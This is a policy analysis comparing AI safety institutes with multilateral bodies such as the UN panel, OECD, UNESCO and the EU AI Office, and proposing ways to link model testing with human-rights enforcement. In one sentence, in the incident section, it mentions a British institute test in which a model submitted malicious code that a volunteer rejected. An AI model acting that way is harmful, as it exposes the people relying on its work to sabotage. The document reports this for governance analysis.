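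The disagreement is smaller than it looks. "Linked to" is a weaker claim than "causes", and the panel's evidence on deaths consists largely of testimony and lawsuits that courts had not yet decided. The panel also cites harmful replies in 9% of interactions but does not explain in its text what kind of interactions the researchers studied. It had newer research to draw on, since the February report covered only work published before December 2025. One of the newer studies, an experiment in the journal *Science*, found that sycophantic chatbots make people more dependent on them, but dependence is very different from psychosis. A health minister who read only the UN's summary might think science had established the cause of these deaths, and one who read only the February report might see little reason to act. Reading both would correct either mistake, so the second review served as a cross-check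 on this subject.

On other points, the agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence, because the two teams were not fully independent. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, had been senior advisers on the February report. The panel also cites that report for some of its most important claims, including that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It also adopted the report's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the reports' shared concerns as a sign of convergence between forums. Some of that convergence comes from shared authors and citations, and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

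The two groups also show a trace of rivalry. United Nations (2026) called the July report "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, although Bengio's other team had published its first edition 18 months earlier. The UN can fairly claim a broader mandate, since every member state could vote on the panel. The panel's independence is more contested, notably by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Bengio's role on both teams probably keeps the rivalry mild, but that depends on his willingness to continue in both.

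### Technical work by multilateral bodies

Multilateral bodies were testing AI before safety institutes existed. In 2018 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization set up a group to develop benchmarks for AI in health care.

The OECD has since built several technical tools. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI in nine areas, from language and problem solving to robotics. Each area has a five-level scale, with the top level roughly equivalent to human ability. This resembles the institutes' work, but the OECD relied on experts' judgements about existing evidence and did not run the tests itself. The indicators are also meant for different readers. An education ministry revising its curriculum doesn't need to know how many hacking tasks a model completed, but it may want to know whether AI can now write and reason as well as a school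 leaver. The indicators therefore do more to make test results useful to such readers than to duplicate them. Their weakness is that they are slow to reflect new models. The first ratings described the systems of late 2024, and today's models are far more capable.

The OECD's work on incidents has a clearer technical use. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and counts human rights violations as harm. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a hazard. Under this definition, a benefits system's wrongful refusal of claimants would count as an incident, though it normally would not under California's law. The British institute's test in July 2026, in which a model submitted malicious code that a volunteer rejected, was probably closer to a hazard.

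Other organisations also record incidents. The UN panel mentions databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the EU will require reports about high-risk systems. Overlapping lists can be used to estimate how many incidents both have missed. For example, one database might contain 200 incidents from a given year and another 150, with 50 in common. If the compilers worked independently, the second list is a sample of all incidents, and the first database contains a third of that sample (50 out of 150). The 200 incidents in the first database would then be about a third of the total, which would be about 600. Together the databases contain 300 incidents, so about 300 are missing from both.

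The estimate will be too low if both databases draw on the same newspapers, and the OECD's monitor does rely on news reports. The method also requires both databases to use the same definition of "incident", which is a good reason to adopt one taxonomy while keeping more than one database. Tanner and colleagues report that American states are moving in this direction, with New York and California coordinating their definitions.

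The OECD also runs the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Developers who choose to take part answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test and secure their models, govern themselves and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026 to include more data sources, and the framework's supporters are encouraging companies to use the OECD's incident taxonomy. But the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at their Évian summit the following month.

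For a large developer, the OECD's form mostly duplicates other reporting. The company may already have published a safety framework under Californian law and given one to the EU AI Office, and a third account of its own procedures isn't independent evidence about them. The form is more useful to readers in countries without such laws, who can at least compare companies' answers to identical questions. An institute could check a company's description of its testing against the institute's own findings, but much of what the institutes find is confidential, and the OECD has no access to it.

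UNESCO comes closest to the institutes' core method. In 2024 it published a study of bias against women and girls in three language models, one of which placed women in domestic roles four times as often as men. The next year, with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence, it issued a guide to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The guide is for organisations without technical staff and concerns harm to women and girls. A teachers' association could use it to check whether a tutoring chatbot steers girls away from science, and a press group could check whether a model will write abusive messages about a woman journalist.

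The British institute's criminal misuse team asks questions similar to UNESCO's, but about illegal images of children. The subjects and testers differ enough that UNESCO isn't repeating the institute's work. An amateur with a guide will miss attacks that a specialist would find, but a journalist who has received hundreds of threats may think of prompts that a specialist wouldn't. If both kinds of tester tried the same model, their results could be checked against each other, but neither UNESCO nor the institute seems to have arranged this.

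The two groups are most likely to conflict over benchmarking methods, because the ITU and the Network are both trying to settle how people should test models. The ITU writes voluntary technical standards, and one of its study groups works on AI benchmarks. It held a workshop on them in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the same month that the Network completed its first best-practice guidance in Seoul. China belongs to the ITU but not to the Network, and a Chinese state research academy used the ITU's summit to launch its plan for pooling evaluation resources.

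The Network and the ITU could become rivals, because a government that dislikes one body's method can turn to the other. The ITU could help avoid this by adopting much of the Network's public guidance, which would not require anyone to join either body. But if the ITU produced a different rule for scoring the same test, a developer could choose whichever rule gave the better result, and neither body could overrule the other.

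### Social and political work by institutes

The British institute's best-known research on society concerns political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 issues, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured each model's effect by comparing the average final rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

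Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, 27% more. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Some common fears were exaggerated. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Size mattered somewhat, with a tenfold increase in training compute predicting a gain of 1.59 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version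 of GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could therefore get much of the persuasive power of a leading company's model.

The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* warns against concluding from this that false claims persuade better, since a model that makes many claims may run out of reliable ones. It is also unclear how many people would hold such long political conversations outside a paid survey.

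A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, who had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, debaters they had coached matched it. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver, and less from special insight into people. In February, Bengio's team had concluded only that AI could be as persuasive as human writers.

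No multilateral body has run experiments on this scale, so the institute isn't duplicating anyone's work. The UN panel used the first study in its chapter on human rights, information and democracy, which is how a division of labour should work. But the panel wrote that further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive and that prompting can add "a further 27%", as if the gains added up. The researchers had measured each gain against its own baseline, so their figures don't show that a developer could get both in full. A short exchange between the two teams would probably have prevented the mistake.

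This research is also in tension with the British government's view that the institute should keep away from political questions. UK AISI published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters in September 2025, seven months after Peter Kyle had ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Persuasion is easier to call a security matter than bias is, because a hostile state could use it, and AISI lists malicious persuasion at scale among its concerns. The researchers also avoided judging anyone's politics by choosing a politically balanced set of issues and measuring how far opinions moved, whatever the direction. An evaluator could study bias without judging anyone's politics in the same way.

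Singapore never made the distinction that Britain did. In late 2024, its government invited people from nine Asian countries, including engineers and specialists in language and culture, to test four language models for cultural stereotypes. They found stereotypes in both English and regional languages. Singapore's partner was Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that later helped UNESCO with its guide.

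Testing for stereotypes is as much "ethics" as UNESCO's own work, but again UNESCO and Singapore duplicated little. UNESCO's guide explains how to run such an exercise, while Singapore ran one and published the findings. Singapore also brought in people who could recognise insults in Thai or Tamil that an automated grader might miss. Both worked with the same non-profit, so experience from one project could help the next. Sharing a partner also makes the projects less independent, because a flaw in the non-profit's method would probably affect both.

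The American centre has done the most political work. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In an evaluation published that September, the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models used for comparison.

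The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 4% against 1% gives the same ratio as 80% against 20%. The choice of narratives matters more. A test made up of one government's false claims can show whether a model repeats them, but not whether American models repeat misleading claims that favour Washington. By Kyle's standard, scientists in a government institute should leave this sort of judgement to politicians, but in this case the politicians had asked for it.

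This is a rivalry between states, not between the two groups of bodies. The underlying question is a good one, and a multilateral body could examine it more credibly. The UN panel cites research covering 37 countries, which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. The research examined how state media affects models through their training data, whichever company built them. An evaluation that applied the same standard to several governments' narratives would properly cross-check the American one, but no body in either group has published one.

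### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific countries later that year. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. That is about 15% of the UN's membership and nearly three times the Network's.

The organisation is the clearest case of rivalry, although its work hardly overlaps with anyone else's. According to Tanner and colleagues, Chinese officials presented their country as a partner that helps others build their own AI capacity, in contrast to an exclusive club. That is an appeal to governments that the Network left out. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. These areas cover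 both safety and development, and a member that got its models, training and testing advice from China would need the Network and the OECD less.

The organisation's relationship with the UN is less hostile. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference (McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). He might have stayed away if he saw the new body mainly as a competitor, though his presence isn't an endorsement. China also takes part in the UN panel and the Dialogue, so it is adding a forum rather than abandoning the existing ones.

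The threat to other bodies is easy to overrate at this stage. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than by making diplomatic commitments. A ministry in Central Asia can download a Chinese model whether or not its government has signed anything. The participants were more worried about the combined effect of the new organisation and Pax Silica, the American supply chain initiative, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Together, they could push countries to pick a side. The ITU and the UN Dialogue would then matter more as places where both sides still meet, but it would be harder to agree on a common benchmark there.

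### How far the simple picture fits

AI safety institutes and multilateral bodies both work on safety and ethics. British government scientists have measured how well AI persuades people on political issues, Singapore has looked for ethnic stereotypes in models, and the American centre has tested models for propaganda. Among the multilateral bodies, the OECD rates what AI can do, UNESCO teaches people to test chatbots by attacking them, and a UN panel reviews the evidence on loss of control over AI.

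The two groups differ more in their powers and products than in the subjects they cover. Among these bodies, only the institutes test frontier models before release, and only the multilateral bodies have negotiated principles and treaties on human rights with dozens of states. A body's access to models and its membership are therefore a better guide to its work than the label "safety" or "ethics". Bodies with engineers and models tend to run experiments, even on questions about democracy, while bodies with many member states tend to write definitions, questionnaires and standards that all their members can use, even on technical matters.

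Straightforward duplication is fairly rare and is mostly a nuisance for companies that fill in several forms. More often, the two groups miss chances to check each other's work. UNESCO and the institutes could test the same model for abuse of women, and the OECD could compare developers' reports with evaluators' findings, but so far they work on these subjects separately. These omissions look natural if one assumes that the two groups have separate jobs.

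## Ways of joining the two kinds of work

Governments could bring testing and rights work closer together in at least four ways. They could give both tasks to one body, as the EU has partly done with its AI Office. Separate bodies could share a secretariat, the office that prepares meetings and circulates documents. These bodies could also meet in one forum, as they did at the UN Dialogue in July 2026, or stay apart and exchange evidence.

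The same five tests apply to each arrangement: whether it gives anyone access to models, whether developers or ministers can influence its findings, how fast it works, whether the people affected have reason to accept it, and whether it protects anybody's rights in practice.

| Arrangement | Access to models | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy | Protection of rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body (EU AI Office) | Legal power over models on the EU market | Less reliant on developers' goodwill, but part of the Commission | Slow to set up | Strong inside the EU, weak outside | In the law, but partly postponed |
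| Shared secretariat | None of its own | Depends on the host | Probably slower with an international host | Greater with an international host | Only if members make it part of the job |
| Common forum (UN Dialogue) | None | No single state or company controls it | One short session a year | The widest | Discussion only |
| Exchange of evidence | Whatever the evaluators already have | Good if developers can't choose or silence the evaluator | Could start without a new organisation | Depends on the law behind the recipient | Good if the recipient has to act |

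### The EU AI Office

The AI Office enforces the part of the AI Act that deals with general-purpose models. Under Article 3 of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model. Harm to rights therefore counts as a systemic risk only if it is related to the capabilities that make the model advanced.

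The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the AI Office and completed in July 2025. Developers can decline to sign it, but they then have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Those who sign the chapter on safety and security must assess four risks for every model in the systemic-risk class:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
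- loss of control over the model;
- help with cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

In their drafts of late 2024, the experts had also listed large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, of March 2025, they moved it to a list of additional risks, including other risks to fundamental rights, that developers would merely consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that legislators had never meant assessing such risks to be voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting process.

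Both sides could find support in the Act. A small model can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, so discrimination isn't obviously specific to advanced capabilities. But the definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and the preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of such a risk. The critics seem to have had the better argument about the text, since legislators are unlikely to have chosen an example that their own definition excluded.

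The final Code is a compromise. Developers must always assess the four listed risks. They must also follow a structured process to identify any other systemic risks from their model, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess those they find. The developer of a model that marks down job applicants for writing in Jamaican English would have to consider discrimination, but could conclude that the bias was not systemic and assess it no further. The AI Office could disagree, and since August 2026 it has had the power to fine developers.

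Most of the Act's safeguards for rights are in another part, which covers "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit and welfare. Suppliers of these systems must examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use one. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that year to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, as scheduled.

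The delay postponed rights safeguards while the duties for the largest models went ahead, so putting safety and rights in one law did not keep them on the same timetable. The official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring, which had applied since February 2025, remained in force, as did data protection and equality law. But for 16 months longer than planned, a public employment agency can introduce a recruitment assistant without the assessment that the Act would have required.

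The EU also divides the work between bodies. The AI Office supervises models, while national authorities will enforce most of the duties for high-risk systems. The EU joins the two kinds of work mainly through a shared law, which connects the two sets of officials and gives them some rights to information from each other.

The AI Office has better access to models than any other member of the Network. It can demand a model for evaluation, including the source code if necessary. But this power covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so testing before release may still depend on cooperation, and a company could keep a model out of Europe. The Office is also part of the Commission, which promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. A court or an equality body doesn't have to weigh those interests against a finding. The arrangement was also slow to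 set up. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine the developer of a general-purpose model.

### A shared secretariat

Setting up a secretariat is much easier than passing a law. The Future Society's *Safer together* sets out three ways for the Network to organise one.

Members could take turns as host, as the G7 countries do. Each would get to shape the agenda, but priorities might change with every host, and experience would be lost at each handover. A permanent office in one country would keep its staff and their experience, though the host's priorities might dominate. An organisation such as the UN or the OECD could also host the office. That would bring existing networks of experts, legal immunity for the institutes and a way to share costs in proportion to national income. The Future Society also expected drawbacks, including slower responses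 to new risks, less attention to frontier AI and more trouble getting companies to share their models.

The UK's appointment as Network Coordinator in December 2025 is closest to the single-country model, although a coordinator need not be permanent. Only an international host would place the Network's staff beside people who work on policy or rights, and the effect would depend on the host. The OECD hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI from 2020. India belonged to that partnership without being an OECD member, so Kenya and Singapore, which are also not members, could stay in the Network if the OECD hosted it. The United States is an OECD member and would probably object less to the OECD than to a UN host. But the OECD is mainly a policy forum, so hosting the Network there would bring testing closer to policy than to human rights law.

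The multilateral side already has a joint secretariat for the UN Dialogue. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, it is made up of the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's office. No safety institute takes part in the secretariat.

The national institutes would keep control of access to AI models, but a secretariat's staff could pass a question from a rights body to the institute best able to answer it, and keep a list of who handles which harm. One or two liaison officers could do this without adopting any of the three models. This arrangement would also fit The Future Society's advice that the Network should work with the UN selectively. The Future Society also advised the UN to balance what it hears from the Network with contributions from other states, so that countries without an institute don't lose influence.

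The Future Society wanted members to recognise one another's evaluations so that developers would not have to repeat tests. This needs caution, because members found the fault in Singapore's settings in 2024 by repeating a test. Recognition is safer for routine tests that several teams have already run. Recognition could also allow a model that one institute had passed without checking for bias to enter every member country without that check.

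### The UN Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the Dialogue's first session, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN's *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* puts safety and human rights in separate breakout sessions in the same two-hour slot. On that timetable, a country with only one official there would have had to choose between them.

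Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Dialogue, expected rights to come up under every theme, but others wanted a separate session on them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. A separate session guarantees rights some time and expert speakers, but it also makes it easier for everyone else to leave the subject to that session. Five civil society coalitions thought something like this had happened, describing the discussion of human rights as "uneven across thematic areas" in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

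Rights came up in the safety session, whose panel included a senior official from the EU's data protection supervisor. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine-made transcript, records proposals from both co-chairs. Rebecca Finlay, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, wanted the UN's scientific panel to link its work to the Network's and suggested using existing human rights frameworks as a baseline for measuring progress on safety. Her Costa Rican co-chair said the world had enough AI principles and needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented". Before the next session, she wanted countries to work on shared terms, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in many languages. Later, they could recognise one another's tests and audits.

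The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows that the second day's programme ended with a 90-minute "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how existing initiatives complement one another. Earlier that afternoon, UN agencies had reported that only 87 of the UN system's 623 AI initiatives, about 14%, involved more than one UN body. If agencies that share a Secretary-General seldom work together on AI, a yearly meeting is unlikely to be enough to get safety institutes and rights bodies to cooperate, since they have no common head.

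The co-chairs published their summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging. The first is that AI has promise for development if countries weigh its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, skills and institutions still determine who benefits. The third is that governments and others must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives should become more coherent and complementary. These points lend general support to joining the two kinds of work, but none mentions testing models or the institutes that do it.

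Child protection may be the best place to start. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identifies it as a theme that stood out in the summary. The British institute already works on AI-generated images of child abuse, and the UN panel already works on children's rights, so neither would have to be persuaded that the subject is within its remit.

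The civil society coalitions were more specific than the co-chairs. They wanted benchmarks based on international human rights law instead of measures that companies choose, and minimum levels of performance for different groups of people when AI is used in medicine, courts and welfare. They also proposed a single list of uses that governments should ban or suspend, which included both mass biometric surveillance and systems that significantly increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

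Human rights law could provide only part of a benchmark. Evaluators can use it to decide which groups to compare, but it rarely sets a pass mark, so a regulator or court would still have to decide which differences were unlawful.

### What governments and other groups put first

In the written consultation, governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. The questionnaire, which OECD (2026) reproduced in its reply, listed safety and human rights as separate options and let each respondent choose up to four themes, so respondents did not have to choose between the two. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, also wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments.

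Governments' own statements differed more clearly on rights. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars concluded that countries disagree on the need for an approach based on human rights.

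However, leaving a subject out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition to it. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's Convention on AI, and its representative in the safety session recommended the OECD Principles, which include human rights, as a foundation for compatible rules. The scholars saw more promise in another recurring theme, access to AI together with the ability to govern it. A government that wants AI for its hospitals also needs people who can check whether it works for all patients. Training them to run tests and impact assessments would serve both priorities.

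Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, objected that the Dialogue's organisers had emphasised access and put opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and rights, as if more AI were always desirable. They also pointed out that the UN has no authority to turn the discussions into enforceable commitments. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, noted that the UN had allocated no new regular funds to the Dialogue, which relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

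Camelli and de Mooij proposed that the Dialogue produce a global framework for evaluating frontier models. The UN panel and regulators would help develop the framework, which would include shared categories of risk and rules on what developers must disclose. This would give countries outside the Network a say in testing methods. But the Dialogue isn't a negotiating body, and it would have to borrow testers from the institutes. The United States, which called the panel and the Dialogue an overreach, would be unlikely to support the proposal. A more modest link is feasible, because South Korea belongs to the Network and its ambassador is a co-chair for the May 2027 session. The ambassador could invite the Network to present its guidance in the session on human rights as well as the one on safety.

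### Independent evaluators and checks in product design

Exchanging evidence only works if outsiders can trust it. When a developer pays for an audit and picks the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect a fee from companies that opt in, and choose their auditors for them.

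The memo slightly overstates its premise when it says that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests and on assessors the companies select, which overlooks the British and American institutes. Its case for private auditors is stronger. Recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so an agency that ran the tests itself would be more exposed to political pressure. The government would still oversee the clearinghouse, but no official would write the findings.

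The weakness is that the fee is optional, so a company with something to hide could stay out. Buyers could discourage this by requiring an audit. The benefit for rights would depend largely on the accreditation standards. If these covered discrimination as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control, an equality body could receive reports from auditors who had seen the model and were independent of its developer. Without discrimination in the standards, the existing gap would remain.

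The UN human rights office is starting instead with the people who design products. On 8 July 2026, the day after the Dialogue closed, its B-Tech project, which focuses on technology companies, and Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies, launched joint work on AI product design. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes the plan. The joint work covers products that companies customise from foundation models, such as the recruitment assistant. It is meant to produce practical tools for "human rights due diligence", in which a company finds, prevents and accounts for its effects on people's rights. It is also meant to help civil society groups get involved while a product is still being designed. The partners plan to produce a guide in early 2027.

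At the launch, participants asked the project to build on the UN's existing principles for business and human rights instead of creating a separate process. They also wanted companies to write rights requirements into their products' technical specifications, and to treat representative data as a condition of scientific validity. This last idea could appeal to both engineers and lawyers. If nobody in the test data writes in Jamaican English, the score doesn't measure how the system performs for applicants who do, and this makes the measurement flawed even before it creates a legal problem.

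The project is too new to have shown results, and companies can ignore its guide. But its focus on finished products complements the institutes' tests of the underlying models. A supplier following the guide could check how its assistant treats applicants, but it often couldn't tell whether any bias it found came from its own instructions or the developer's model. It would need test results for the model and someone to send its own results to.

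### From a test finding to a rights inquiry

Suppose the British institute's staff are testing a new model's safeguards in different varieties of English and come across the bias against applicants who write in Jamaican English. It is not their job to decide whether the bias leads to unlawful discrimination, so a working referral would pass the finding to a body that can decide, such as Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission.

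The staff would need a rule for when to refer a result, so that they didn't have to make legal judgements. Referring every statistically significant difference between groups that equality law protects would produce false alarms. If a model treats everybody alike and an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the evaluator repeats the tests on fresh CVs and refers only the differences that appear both times, the expected number of false alarms falls from 1 to 0.05 (20 × 0.05²). A minimum size for the difference would exclude real but trivial differences.

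The file should include the model version, the prompts, the settings, the size of the difference and its uncertainty, and any gaps in the testing. The Commission would also need to know which employers use the model. The institute is unlikely to know this, and the developer may know only its direct customers, so the Commission would need to be able to get the names from the developer and then from the suppliers.

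Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the developer lent the model voluntarily and might stop doing so if the institute reported it to a regulator. The institute and the developer could agree on referrals in advance and borrow a practice from computer security, where researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. The institute would tell the developer first, so that it could retrain the model. If the developer released the model with the bias still there, the institute would send the file to the regulator. There is less reason to wait if the model is already on the market.

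The two bodies would also have to agree on what their terms mean. In the UN's safety session, Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys described his firm's attempt to match AI rules from different sources automatically. In one international standard, "transparency" meant that a company could explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it meant supplying evidence such as system logs. Ahmed advised comparing the individual requirements instead of the headings. For a referral, the institute could similarly send the paired CVs and the model's scores without using the word "bias".

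Britain could arrange all this through an agreement between the institute and the Commission, without reversing Peter Kyle's decision on the institute's focus. The institute's staff would pass on any evidence of discrimination they happened to find. But evaluators who aren't looking for discrimination will seldom find it, so the Commission would also need a way to ask the institute to test for it.

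The EU's AI Act gives rights bodies a route to technical testing. Under Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents the Act requires for a high-risk system. If the documents don't show whether the law has been broken, the rights body can ask the national market regulator to organise a technical test. If the regulator can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75 allows it to ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

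This route starts when a rights body suspects a problem. The Act doesn't appear to require the AI Office to alert an equality body if the Office's evaluators find the problem first. EU legislators also postponed the high-risk duties, so suppliers of recruitment tools don't have to produce most of the documents until December 2027. An equality body that suspects discrimination before then may have few documents to request.
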